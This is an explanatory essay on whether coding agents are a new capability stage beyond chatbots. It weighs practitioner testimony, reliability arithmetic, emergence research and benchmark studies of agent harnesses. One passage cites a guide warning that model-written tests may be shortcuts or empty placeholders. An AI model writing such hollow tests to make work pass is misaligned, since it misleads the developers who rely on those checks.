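# Whether coding agents are a new stage of AI capability compared with chatbots, and how to judge it

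## What the claim says and how a coding agent differs from a chatbot

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop, with tools that let it read and edit a program's files, run the code and respond to the result. A chatbot may use the same model, but it only returns text, which a person must copy, run and check. Anthropic introduced its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed a little later. For most of that year, experienced programmers disagreed about whether such tools were worth the effort of supervising them. Around the turn of 2026, many of them, including former sceptics, said that something had changed. People still disagree about what changed and whether any measurement supports the claim.

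### The claim of late 2025

The best-known wording of the claim comes from Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django. In a note of 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that the models of the previous November were only incrementally better than their predecessors but had crossed an "invisible capability line" that opened up much harder coding problems. He named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December and his later accounts name GPT-5.1. Martin Fowler, a veteran author on software design, repeated both Willison's wording and the GPT-5.2 error. Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) describes the key moment as Opus 4.5 together with the Claude Code harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop.

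In daily work, the threshold was a matter of reliability. Willison recalled in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that before Opus 4.5 he had to correct Claude Code so often that it was not clearly faster than working unaided. Afterwards, its first result was generally right. The threshold's exact position is less clear, since accounts differ on whether "mostly works" describes agents before or after it. In a talk in May, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison said agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work", while Lenny's Newsletter, introducing an interview with him, placed the change between "mostly works" and "actually works". The change was also not obvious at the time. Willison titled his post on the release of Opus 4.5 *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), and talk of an inflection point came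 later.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, seems to have changed his mind about agents. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people should expect a decade of agents rather than a year of them, and said of the agents then available that "they just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he still wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November, that agents wrote about 80 percent of it in December, and that by January he was describing a "threshold of coherence" and a phase change in software engineering. A month later, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, he said that the change had come "not gradually" but in December specifically, and that agents basically had not worked before then.

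Karpathy's reversal is less complete than it looks. In October he used "agent" to mean something "almost like an employee or an intern", which Willison (2025) noted at the time was different from Willison's own definition. Even then, The Decoder reported, Karpathy saw some practical benefit in Codex and Claude Code. In January he described dictating code to a tool that makes the conceptual errors of a hasty junior developer and that anyone whose code matters should watch closely. A person can consistently believe that no agent could replace an intern and that agents should write most of his code. The sharp change in Karpathy's working habits within a few weeks is still some evidence, though it comes from one very unusual programmer.

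In *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in September 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called coding perhaps the only use of AI in which he had felt slow, gradual improvement. The stages he listed were single functions around 2021, short scripts around 2022, small projects around 2025 and, at a guess, complex commercial codebases around 2027. But he also called the new command-line agents, which a developer directs from a text window, the largest gain in AI coding for some years. After Opus 4.5 he moved closer to Willison's view, and the subtitle of Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* refers to agents crossing "a meaningful threshold".

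Willison's account also gives some support to the view that progress is gradual. By November 2026 he had counted three inflection points in twelve months: agents became reliable, then models could work through almost any problem given a clear goal and the right tools, and then they improved sharply at 3D modelling and game design. He was wondering about a fourth. Steady progress would feel much the same to a daily user like him, because gradual improvement can seem sudden when it crosses a threshold.

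Many programmers noticed no dividing line. In December 2025, Thorsten Ball wondered in *Joy & Curiosity #66* how very good programmers among his friends could call agents useless when he had watched one finish jobs that would have taken him days. Eleven months later, in *Joy & Curiosity #105*, he described the same split and said it was because the doubters had hardly used the latest models. Ball works at Amp, which makes a coding agent, so he has an interest in this explanation. He also doesn't consider that the two groups may write different kinds of software.

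### How software gets made

Nearly every study of these tools counts repositories, commits, pull requests, reviews, merges or releases. A repository stores a program's files (its codebase) and the history of every change to them. A commit is a saved set of changes to those files, with a short note on their purpose. A pull request is a proposal to add related commits to the main version that everyone else builds on. In a review, a colleague reads the changes, asks for corrections, and accepts or refuses them. Accepting a pull request is called merging it. A release is a copy of the main version that the team publishes under a number, such as 2.4.

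Developers also write tests, short programs that feed the main program a known input and report an error if the wrong answer comes back.

A tool can speed up one stage of software development without speeding up the next. If colleagues need a week to review what an agent wrote in an hour, the number of commits may double while users see nothing new.

### Four forms of tool

Autocomplete is the oldest form. As the developer types, the tool proposes the next words or lines, which the developer can accept with a keystroke. GitHub Copilot worked this way when it appeared in 2021. Autocomplete saves typing, but the developer still decides what to build, where each piece goes and whether it works.

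A chatbot takes a request in ordinary language and returns a whole function or script, or an explanation of an error message. In its basic form, it has access only to what the person pastes into the conversation, and it cannot run the code it writes. The person has to copy code and results between the conversation and the program.

A synchronous agent works on the developer's machine. It finds and reads the files, proposes a plan, and edits and runs the code while the developer watches, approves or interrupts. An asynchronous agent receives a task, works alone, usually on a remote computer, and returns a pull request. In his review of the year, *2025*, Willison described it as "a system you can prompt and forget". The developer states the task and judges the result, and judging may well be harder for someone who did not see the work.

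In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) draw their main distinction between assistants inside a code editor and agents. They describe agents as working without continuous guidance across entire codebases, breaking a job into steps, and delivering pull requests, whereas the older assistants offered suggestions in the text. The two categories overlap in their own examples, where Cursor, a code editor with AI features, appears as an assistant for its early suggestions and as an agent for its later agent feature. By February 2026, Cursor could run up to eight agents at once on a single codebase, according to AI Central's *The New Bottleneck*.

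Product names don't show which kind of tool is meant either. "Codex" has referred to the model behind the first Copilot, a command-line agent and a web agent that works unattended, and Copilot has since added an agent. So a finding about "Copilot users" may concern autocomplete or agents, depending on the year and which feature they had switched on.

### The agent loop, and one bug fixed twice

A language model by itself produces only text. The harness turns some of that text into action. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, say to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. A typical run goes like this:

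1. Read: the agent takes in the task and searches the codebase for the files that bear on it.
2. Plan: it writes out the changes it intends to make.
3. Edit: it changes the files.
4. Run the tests.
5. Read the errors, if there are any.
6. Revise the edit and test again, as often as necessary.
7. Stop, when the model returns a final report with no further request, when the run reaches a limit on time or cost, or when the person interrupts.

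A coding agent relies on test results to guide all its work, which is a weakness because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team*, a guide for engineering managers, tells engineers to check that tests written by the model are not shortcuts or empty placeholders.

In an invented example, an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more but charges for delivery when a customer spends exactly 50. The program checks for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". The developer doesn't know that the part of the program that prints invoices has its own copy of the mistaken rule. Correcting the rule at checkout makes a test fail, because the checkout and the invoice no longer agree.

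| Step | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the bug | person | person |
| Find the file with the delivery rule | person | agent |
| Put its text before the model | person | agent |
| Write the correction | chatbot | agent |
| Put the correction into the file | person | agent |
| Run the tests; one fails | person | agent |
| Bring the error message to the model | person | agent |
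| Find the invoice file and supply its text | person | agent |
| Write the second correction | chatbot | agent |
| Put it into the file | person | agent |
| Run the tests again; all pass | person | agent |
| Save the change as a commit | person | agent |
| Read the finished change and judge it | person | person |

The person does eleven of the thirteen steps when using the chatbot and two when using the agent. If a synchronous agent asked permission before each edit and command, the person would also have to give five quick approvals, for two edits, two test runs and the commit.

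But the chatbot wrote both corrections, so the agent saved labour in this example without showing a new ability. The case for a new ability has to rest on longer jobs. Each round with the chatbot takes the person roughly four steps (supply the text, paste in the answer, run the tests, carry back the error), so a job of 200 rounds would take about 800 steps, and hardly anyone would sit through it. An agent might do it overnight. Much of the argument depends on whether that is a new kind of task or an old kind with the drudgery removed.

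### Three claims, and where to put the credit

People who talk about a November inflection conflate three claims that can be true or false separately. The task claim is that agents complete kinds of tasks that chatbots could not, however people used them. The trend claim is that capability rose faster than its earlier trend. The output claim is that agents increase the amount of useful finished software, not just the amount of code.

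Even the best-known proponents of the view make different claims. Willison's formula comes close to the task claim, but by saying "incrementally" he more or less gives up the trend claim. Karpathy's "not gradually" points towards the trend claim, but he was describing how programming had changed, and working habits can change abruptly while the tools improve steadily.

Early testimony gives the output claim little support. OpenAI writes in its guide that work which once took its teams weeks now takes days, but it gives no figures and it sells the tool. Karpathy reported that agents expanded what he took on more than they sped him up, because he started projects that had not been worth the effort before. Such projects may have little lasting value. Over the 2025 holidays, Willison had an agent build a program for running JavaScript inside Python that, by his own account, nobody needed, and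 he has since quietly retired quite a few other projects from those weeks. The gains people feel can also differ from measured ones. Ross Taylor, whom Lambert interviewed in the summer of 2025, described days with Claude Code that felt amazing but on which he was fairly sure he had done less work.

It is unclear whether a change comes from the model, the harness or both. In September 2025, Lambert gave informal evidence from his own use that the harness matters. He had found large differences in quality when using the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, in GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. He had also tried OpenAI's new GPT-5-Codex model in an outdated version of the Codex software, and saw a massive improvement when he updated the software.

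It is unclear whether the model or the product caused the jump that followed the release of Opus 4.5 in November. Claude Code was already nine months old by then, which suggests that the new model was the cause. But Lambert felt the jump only some weeks after the release, and suspected that a small change to the product had caused it. Lawson, a programmer, had thought a year earlier that language models were unfit for real software development. In *AI tribalism* (2026), Lawson was sure that "some threshold was reached" but did not know whether to credit Opus 4.5, its training or the design of Claude Code.

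Willison attributes the gain to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance by running tests, and training reinforces the ones that pass. He says OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 on this, aiming above all to improve the code their models wrote inside the companies' own harnesses. If he is right, part of the gain comes from the fit between model and harness, which makes the question harder to settle.

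Fowler and Willison both point out that the Christmas break gave busy developers a couple of free weeks to try the new tools. Some of the jump that people date to December may therefore have been developers noticing what agents had been able to do since November or earlier. We can't tell from developers' accounts how much each cause contributed, but experiments can at least separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by holding one fixed and swapping the other.

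## What would count as a new stage of capability

"New stage" has no agreed definition, so anyone can make the label fit coding agents or not by choosing a convenient one. The claims about tasks, trends and output are easier to test, because each implies something we should not observe if the claim were false.

### Could a chatbot have done it?

The claim that agents can do tasks chatbots can't holds only if chatbots fail even with plenty of time, many attempts, and a person who runs the code, pastes in every correction and brings back every error message. If a chatbot eventually succeeds with that help, agents have only reduced the time and effort the task takes. A handful of failures doesn't show that a chatbot can't do the task, because one that succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts still has about a two-in-three chance of failing twenty times in a row.

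The test must also specify which model the chatbot uses. If it uses the same model as the agent, the patient person is doing the harness's work by hand, and together they could eventually do almost anything the agent could. The strict form of the test can therefore show that a new model makes a new kind of task possible, but it can hardly ever show this for a new harness. A more practical version adds a time limit, so that the chatbot fails if using it takes the person longer than writing the program unaided. A job of 200 rounds, with about 800 manual steps, could easily exceed that limit even if the chatbot can handle every round.

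### How far ahead of the trend?

The trend claim needs a unit for the size of a jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and now an invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years on the old trend. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The group ignores jumps of less than ten years and calls jumps of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was so clear that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation.

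Ten years of progress is too coarse a threshold for AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in early 2025 that the length of tasks agents could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, a 145,000-fold increase. To meet the threshold, agents would have to go straight from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person more than seventy years of full-time work. But we can still measure jumps in months of progress. If a model appeared three months after its predecessor and could handle tasks four times as long, it would have made 14 months of progress in three, putting it 11 months ahead of the trend.

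AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends that the group chose because they looked likely to contain jumps, and 20 of them did. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was not more than ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years of competition results. A development can evidently start an era without passing this test, perhaps because the threshold is so coarse.

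The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress if the researcher fits a linear or exponential curve, but none with a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential. Anyone who claims that agents broke a trend should therefore specify the curve, and preferably choose it before seeing the agents' results.

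A trend can also become steeper. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. We can't tell from a single unusually good model whether it is a one-off jump or part of a faster trend, and AI Impacts generally recognises a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. We therefore need to know about later models to judge those of November 2025.

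### Does more finished work come out?

The history of the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, shows why the output claim needs its own test. AI Impacts lists several measures of progress in gins, from how much cotton a machine could clean per minute in a laboratory to how much users cleaned per worker per day, with or without an adjustment for quality. It estimates that Eli Whitney's 1793 gin was a jump of 10 to 25 years of progress in pounds of cotton per person per day, but tentatively doubts that it was a large jump in cost relative to the value of the cotton.

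Benchmark scores measure how coding agents perform under test conditions, while commits and pull requests measure intermediate work. The claim that agents increase output is about finished software, so testing it requires counting releases, working features or something else that reaches users, and comparing that count with what the same people would have produced without agents. Even releases are an imperfect measure, since a team can release more often without releasing anything better.

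### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on a test of short sums stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and then rose sharply.

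Wei and colleagues also applied the term "emergent" to techniques. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer worked better than asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. A harness may work the same way. A loop that keeps supplying error messages will do little good if the model misreads most of them, but it could become very useful once the model reads them correctly.

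Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer, as p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the share of perfect answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent, which looks like a sudden ability. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25 over the same range, which looks gradual.

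"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using multiplication and addition problems and four models from the GPT-3 family. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many characters were wrong, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, so they had seemed incapable partly because there were too few questions. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

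Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, but they doubted that this was the whole explanation, and some later experiments support them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and compared their scores with their training loss, a continuous measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four sets of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. The researchers also used two continuous scores on two of the four sets. The probability that the models gave to the right answer began to rise at the same threshold. The other score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities, was already improving before the threshold, so it is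 less clear evidence.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting point fell into clusters by performance on an addition task, even when the score was continuous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others.

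Sudden and gradual progress can also coexist. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites the hypothesis that models learn many small skills abruptly but at different times, which together produce a smooth curve. If so, a smooth trend in coding ability would not refute the task claim, because some kinds of task could still have become possible all at once.

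All this research compares models during or after training, mostly on short questions, so it applies to coding agents only by analogy. But coding benchmarks usually give credit only if the program passes every test, and Schaeffer and colleagues distrust this kind of score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends that researchers replace such scores with continuous ones where possible, separate easy tasks from hard ones, and vary the prompts before they claim emergence. For agents, continuous measures could include the share of tests passed or the minutes of human correction per task.

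### When a threshold matters anyway

Users often get little value from code that is only partly correct. An online shop, for example, can't do much with a checkout that is 95 percent correct. A gradual improvement in the model can therefore make a sudden difference to the person using it.

Suppose a job takes a developer an hour by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes. If the agent fails, the developer still has to do the job by hand. The expected time with the agent is therefore 30 minutes plus 60 minutes times the chance of failure. That is 63 minutes at a success rate of 45 percent and 57 minutes at 55 percent, so between those two rates the developer should go from never using the agent for such jobs to always using it.

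So a modest improvement can turn a non-user into a constant user, which may be what happened to Karpathy. But the gain is only three minutes an hour when they switch, rising to 24 minutes at a success rate of 90 percent. A sudden change of habits is therefore good evidence of a threshold, but not of a jump in productivity.

A second threshold comes when failures are so rare, or so easy to spot, that nobody has to watch the agent work. The developer can then run several agents at once or do something else, so checking time no longer limits the gain in the same way.

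### The arithmetic of long jobs

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for digits also applies to a long job in which every step has to be right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen success rate s, as ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50 percent and small error rates, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the job a model can complete.

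| Reliability per step | Success over 200 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 34 |
| 99% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.8% | 67% | 346 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 98 to 99.9 percent takes it from almost always failing a 200-step job to usually completing it, although the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Schaeffer and colleagues use this mathematics to argue that nothing sudden happened inside the model. Sinha and colleagues use it to make the compatible argument that gains that look small can have great economic value.

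An agent can also reach a higher row without a better model, by checking its own work. Suppose each step is 98 percent reliable, and the agent finds and fixes 90 percent of its mistakes by running tests. Only 0.2 percent of steps then leave a lasting error, which raises effective reliability to 99.8 percent and the chance of success over 200 steps from 2 percent to 67 percent.

The 90 percent repair rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At a repair rate of 50 percent, the job succeeds 13 percent of the time, and at 75 percent, it succeeds about 37 percent of the time. The actual rate will depend on the tests, since an agent is unlikely to repair a mistake that no test reveals. The calculation also leaves out mistakes the agent makes while repairing others.

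Repair doesn't require an agent, though. A person can paste error messages into a chatbot, which gives it the same chance to correct itself. Even without repair, a chatbot with a 2 percent chance of success would finish the job at least once in fifty independent attempts about 64 percent of the time, if someone could recognise a successful attempt. The chatbot could therefore already do such a job by the strict test of the task claim, but probably not by the practical test.

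### Are errors independent?

Sinha and colleagues also assumed constant reliability and no self-correction, but only in their formula. They then ran experiments to see how models behave. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

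Reliability fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier answers that the model could see. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models performed better with a long, correct record, but wrong answers in the record still made them less accurate. Errors in these models were not independent, and estimating the chance of completing n steps as p^n, where p is the accuracy on the first step, would be much too optimistic.

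Qwen3 models did not show self-conditioning when they reasoned at length before answering. Using a larger model or prompting it to check its own answers did not have the same effect. Removing earlier answers from the model's view also helped, which a harness can do. The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without any reasoning, managed no more than six. The models date from 2025, and keeping a running total is very different from working on a codebase. The experiments also did not measure how often an agent fixes its mistakes with the help of tests.

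For more realistic work, the main evidence comes from METR's tests of agents on software and research tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted those results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-day tasks. To succeed 80 percent of the time, it needs tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and for 99 percent, about a seventieth as long.

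Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. The second inference is weaker, because an agent that makes many mistakes and repairs nine in ten at a steady rate would produce the same curve as one that makes few mistakes and repairs none.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted another researcher's finding that a falling risk of failure fits the data better than a constant one. The new curve has a shape parameter, k, which equals 1 if the risk is constant and is lower if the risk falls. It is about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent would succeed on 35 percent of tasks twice as long as its half-life, compared with 25 percent if the risk were constant. On tasks a tenth as long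 as its half-life, it would succeed 84 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent. Ord also warned that another curve fits just as well and gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times longer, so predictions about high reliability are very uncertain.

A measured risk of failure per step that falls over time doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time on easy jobs and 98 percent of the time on hard ones, and half of all jobs are easy. Over 200 steps, its average success rate is 42 percent. If the risk were constant and the same for every job, the rate over 400 steps would be 17 percent, but it is 34 percent because nearly all the remaining successes are easy jobs. The risk seems to fall although it is constant within every job. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

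Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the general point and proposes a way round it that uses how often two runs of the same task both succeed. In METR's data, this method gave no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task. In the older of two data sets, it suggested that the risk rises for the five leading models. In the newer set, it suggested a rise for most leading models, but for none once Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. Even a rising risk might only mean that longer tasks get harder for agents faster than they do for people.

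We therefore don't know whether a coding agent's errors pile up or become rarer as it works. The table illustrates how strongly success on long jobs depends on small differences in reliability, but its figures are not predictions of how a particular agent will do.

### Misleading comparisons

Whether progress looks like a jump can depend on the metric. Nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence was weak. It is easy to make a similar mistake with coding tools, such as by treating an increase in commits as proof of greater ability. The safest course is to choose the measure before looking at the results and apply it to both chatbots and coding agents.

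People also compare the best demonstration of a new tool with average use of the old one. If an agent succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, someone who tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one impressive result, while ten people who try once each can expect about two successes in total. According to work cited by Zhao, METR's agents needed tasks 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter to have an even chance of succeeding in four runs out of four than to have an even chance in a single run.

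The user's contribution is easy to overlook because an account of the finished program may well not mention it. In the 200-step job at 98 percent reliability per step, without repair, an agent working alone would need an average of about 57 complete attempts, or over 11,000 steps, to succeed once. If a developer checks the work after every 50 steps and has the agent redo any faulty stretch, the expected total is about 550 steps. The developer makes about eleven checks, including those on redone stretches, and reduces the agent's work by a factor of twenty.

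People often also credit the model with gains that come from the harness. In the repair example, the success rate rose from 2 to 67 percent with the same model. Someone who saw that rise when comparing last year's chatbot with this year's agent could easily attribute it to a more intelligent model.

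## Benchmark experiments on what the agent harness adds

Researchers who try to separate the model's contribution from the harness's most often use SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents.

### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 problems from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. Each problem began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer later resolved with a pull request. The model receives the issue text and the codebase from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then grade the result. Some fail on the old code and pass only if the change resolves the issue. The others passed before the change and should still pass, so they catch changes that break other code. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

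Two subsets are widely used. Lite has 300 self-contained problems, mainly bug fixes. Verified has 500, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the full set. A search program picked the files that best matched the wording of the issue, and the model wrote its change in one go, without being able to look around the codebase or run anything.

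### The same model with and without a loop

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, tested the same model in three setups. In the first, the model answered once, from retrieved files, as Claude 2 had done. In the second, it worked in a loop with an ordinary Linux command line. The third used their own harness, SWE-agent, which has a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files and rejects edits that would leave syntax errors in the code.

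| Model and test set | Retrieval only | Plain command line | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, full set | 1.31% | no figure | 12.47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | 2.67% | 11.00% | 18.00% |
| Claude 3 Opus, full set | 3.79% | no figure | 10.46% |
| Claude 3 Opus, Lite | 4.33% | no figure | 13.00% |

On Lite, GPT-4 Turbo gained about eight points from the loop and another seven from better commands. Removing the special editing command lowered the score from 18 to 10.3 percent. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, as a code editor does for a person, the score was 12 percent. That was worse than the 15.7 percent with no search tool, because the model tended to go through every result.

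This is the clearest same-model evidence that a harness can multiply a benchmark score, but the retrieval condition is a poor substitute for a patient person using a chatbot, because nobody ran the code, pasted back an error message or asked for a second attempt. With someone doing those things, a chatbot would presumably have scored above 1.31 percent, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

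The agent also cost far more, about $1.60 per task against 13 cents, so the same money would have bought a dozen retrieval attempts. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, tried something close to that. Their program takes GPT-4o through a fixed sequence of steps:

1. The model names the files most likely to need changing, then the relevant functions, then the places to edit.
2. It writes 40 candidate patches (proposed changes to the code).
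3. It also writes candidate tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the program runs them on the old code to see which ones do.
4. The program runs the project's existing tests and the new test on the patches, and submits the patch that occurs most often among the survivors.

The model never decides what to do next. The program solved 96 of the 300 Lite problems, or 32 percent, at a cost of 70 cents per problem. AutoCodeRover-v2, an open-source agent using the same model, solved 92. Some closed commercial systems did better, solving up to 43 percent. One of them, MentatBot, solved 38 percent using GPT-4o.

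So in 2024, letting a model choose its own actions added little to what it could do on this benchmark. Most of the gain came from finding the right files, making many attempts and running the tests, all of which a determined person with a chatbot could have done by hand. At best, the early results therefore support the practical version of the task claim, which counts the person's time, but not the strict version. Xia and colleagues thought that agents did poorly because a run could take 30 or 40 turns and one wrong step could spoil the rest. Later models may well recover better from such mistakes, which would make this result out of date.

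### Commercial harnesses against simple ones

More recent experiments mostly compare one agent harness with another. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examined whether the leading commercial harnesses outperform the two plain ones that METR uses in its tests, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

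METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. To check whether any differences could be due to chance, METR resampled its results at random many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so it may have done slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

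This counts against the idea that Opus 4.5 was impressive because of Claude Code, but it isn't conclusive. METR's tasks run without a human, while both products are mostly for people who check in as the work goes on. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. METR also tested the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version that goes with the harness. The METR researcher doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling was seven months of progress at the rate METR estimated in early 2025, so the tests could still have missed a sizeable harness effect.

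The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models and harnesses under common conditions, produced a very different result. Its founding paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues write that harnesses strongly affect accuracy and cost, but that researchers seldom compare them. Researchers had previously run four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

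One of the nine, CORE-Bench Hard, asks an agent to reproduce the computations in published scientific papers. According to the leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, that model scored 42 percent with CORE-Agent, a harness specialised for such work, and 33 percent with a general-purpose one. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a run of the same model using Claude Code. That run scored 78 percent at about half of CORE-Agent's cost, according to the leaderboard's page for *Claude Code*. The team checked the run, corrected some grading errors by hand, and reported the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

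The percentages imply a test set of 45 tasks, so changing the harness raised the number the model solved from 19 to 35, which is too large a difference to be luck. METR's results may differ from the leaderboard's simply because their baselines differ. ReAct constrains the model very little, while CORE-Agent dates from 2024 and may have held back a model that no longer needed its guidance. A bad harness can make a good model score poorly, but an elaborate harness won't necessarily do better than a simple one.

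Comparisons of a current model in an agent and in a chat product are harder to find. Snorkel AI, which hosts benchmarks, lists one on MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, passed 16 tasks (15.8 percent) in Codex and 8 (7.9 percent) in ChatGPT. With so few passes, the difference could well be due to chance, and the tasks aren't programming tasks. ChatGPT also has tools now, so it is no longer a pure chatbot.

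### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of memory

The largest recent harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a score of 60 percent does not mean the model finished 60 percent of the games.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gave results for the model in two harnesses. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

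| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what they keep from one action to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and when the record grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. On the games that both solved, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and were 3.66 times as fast.

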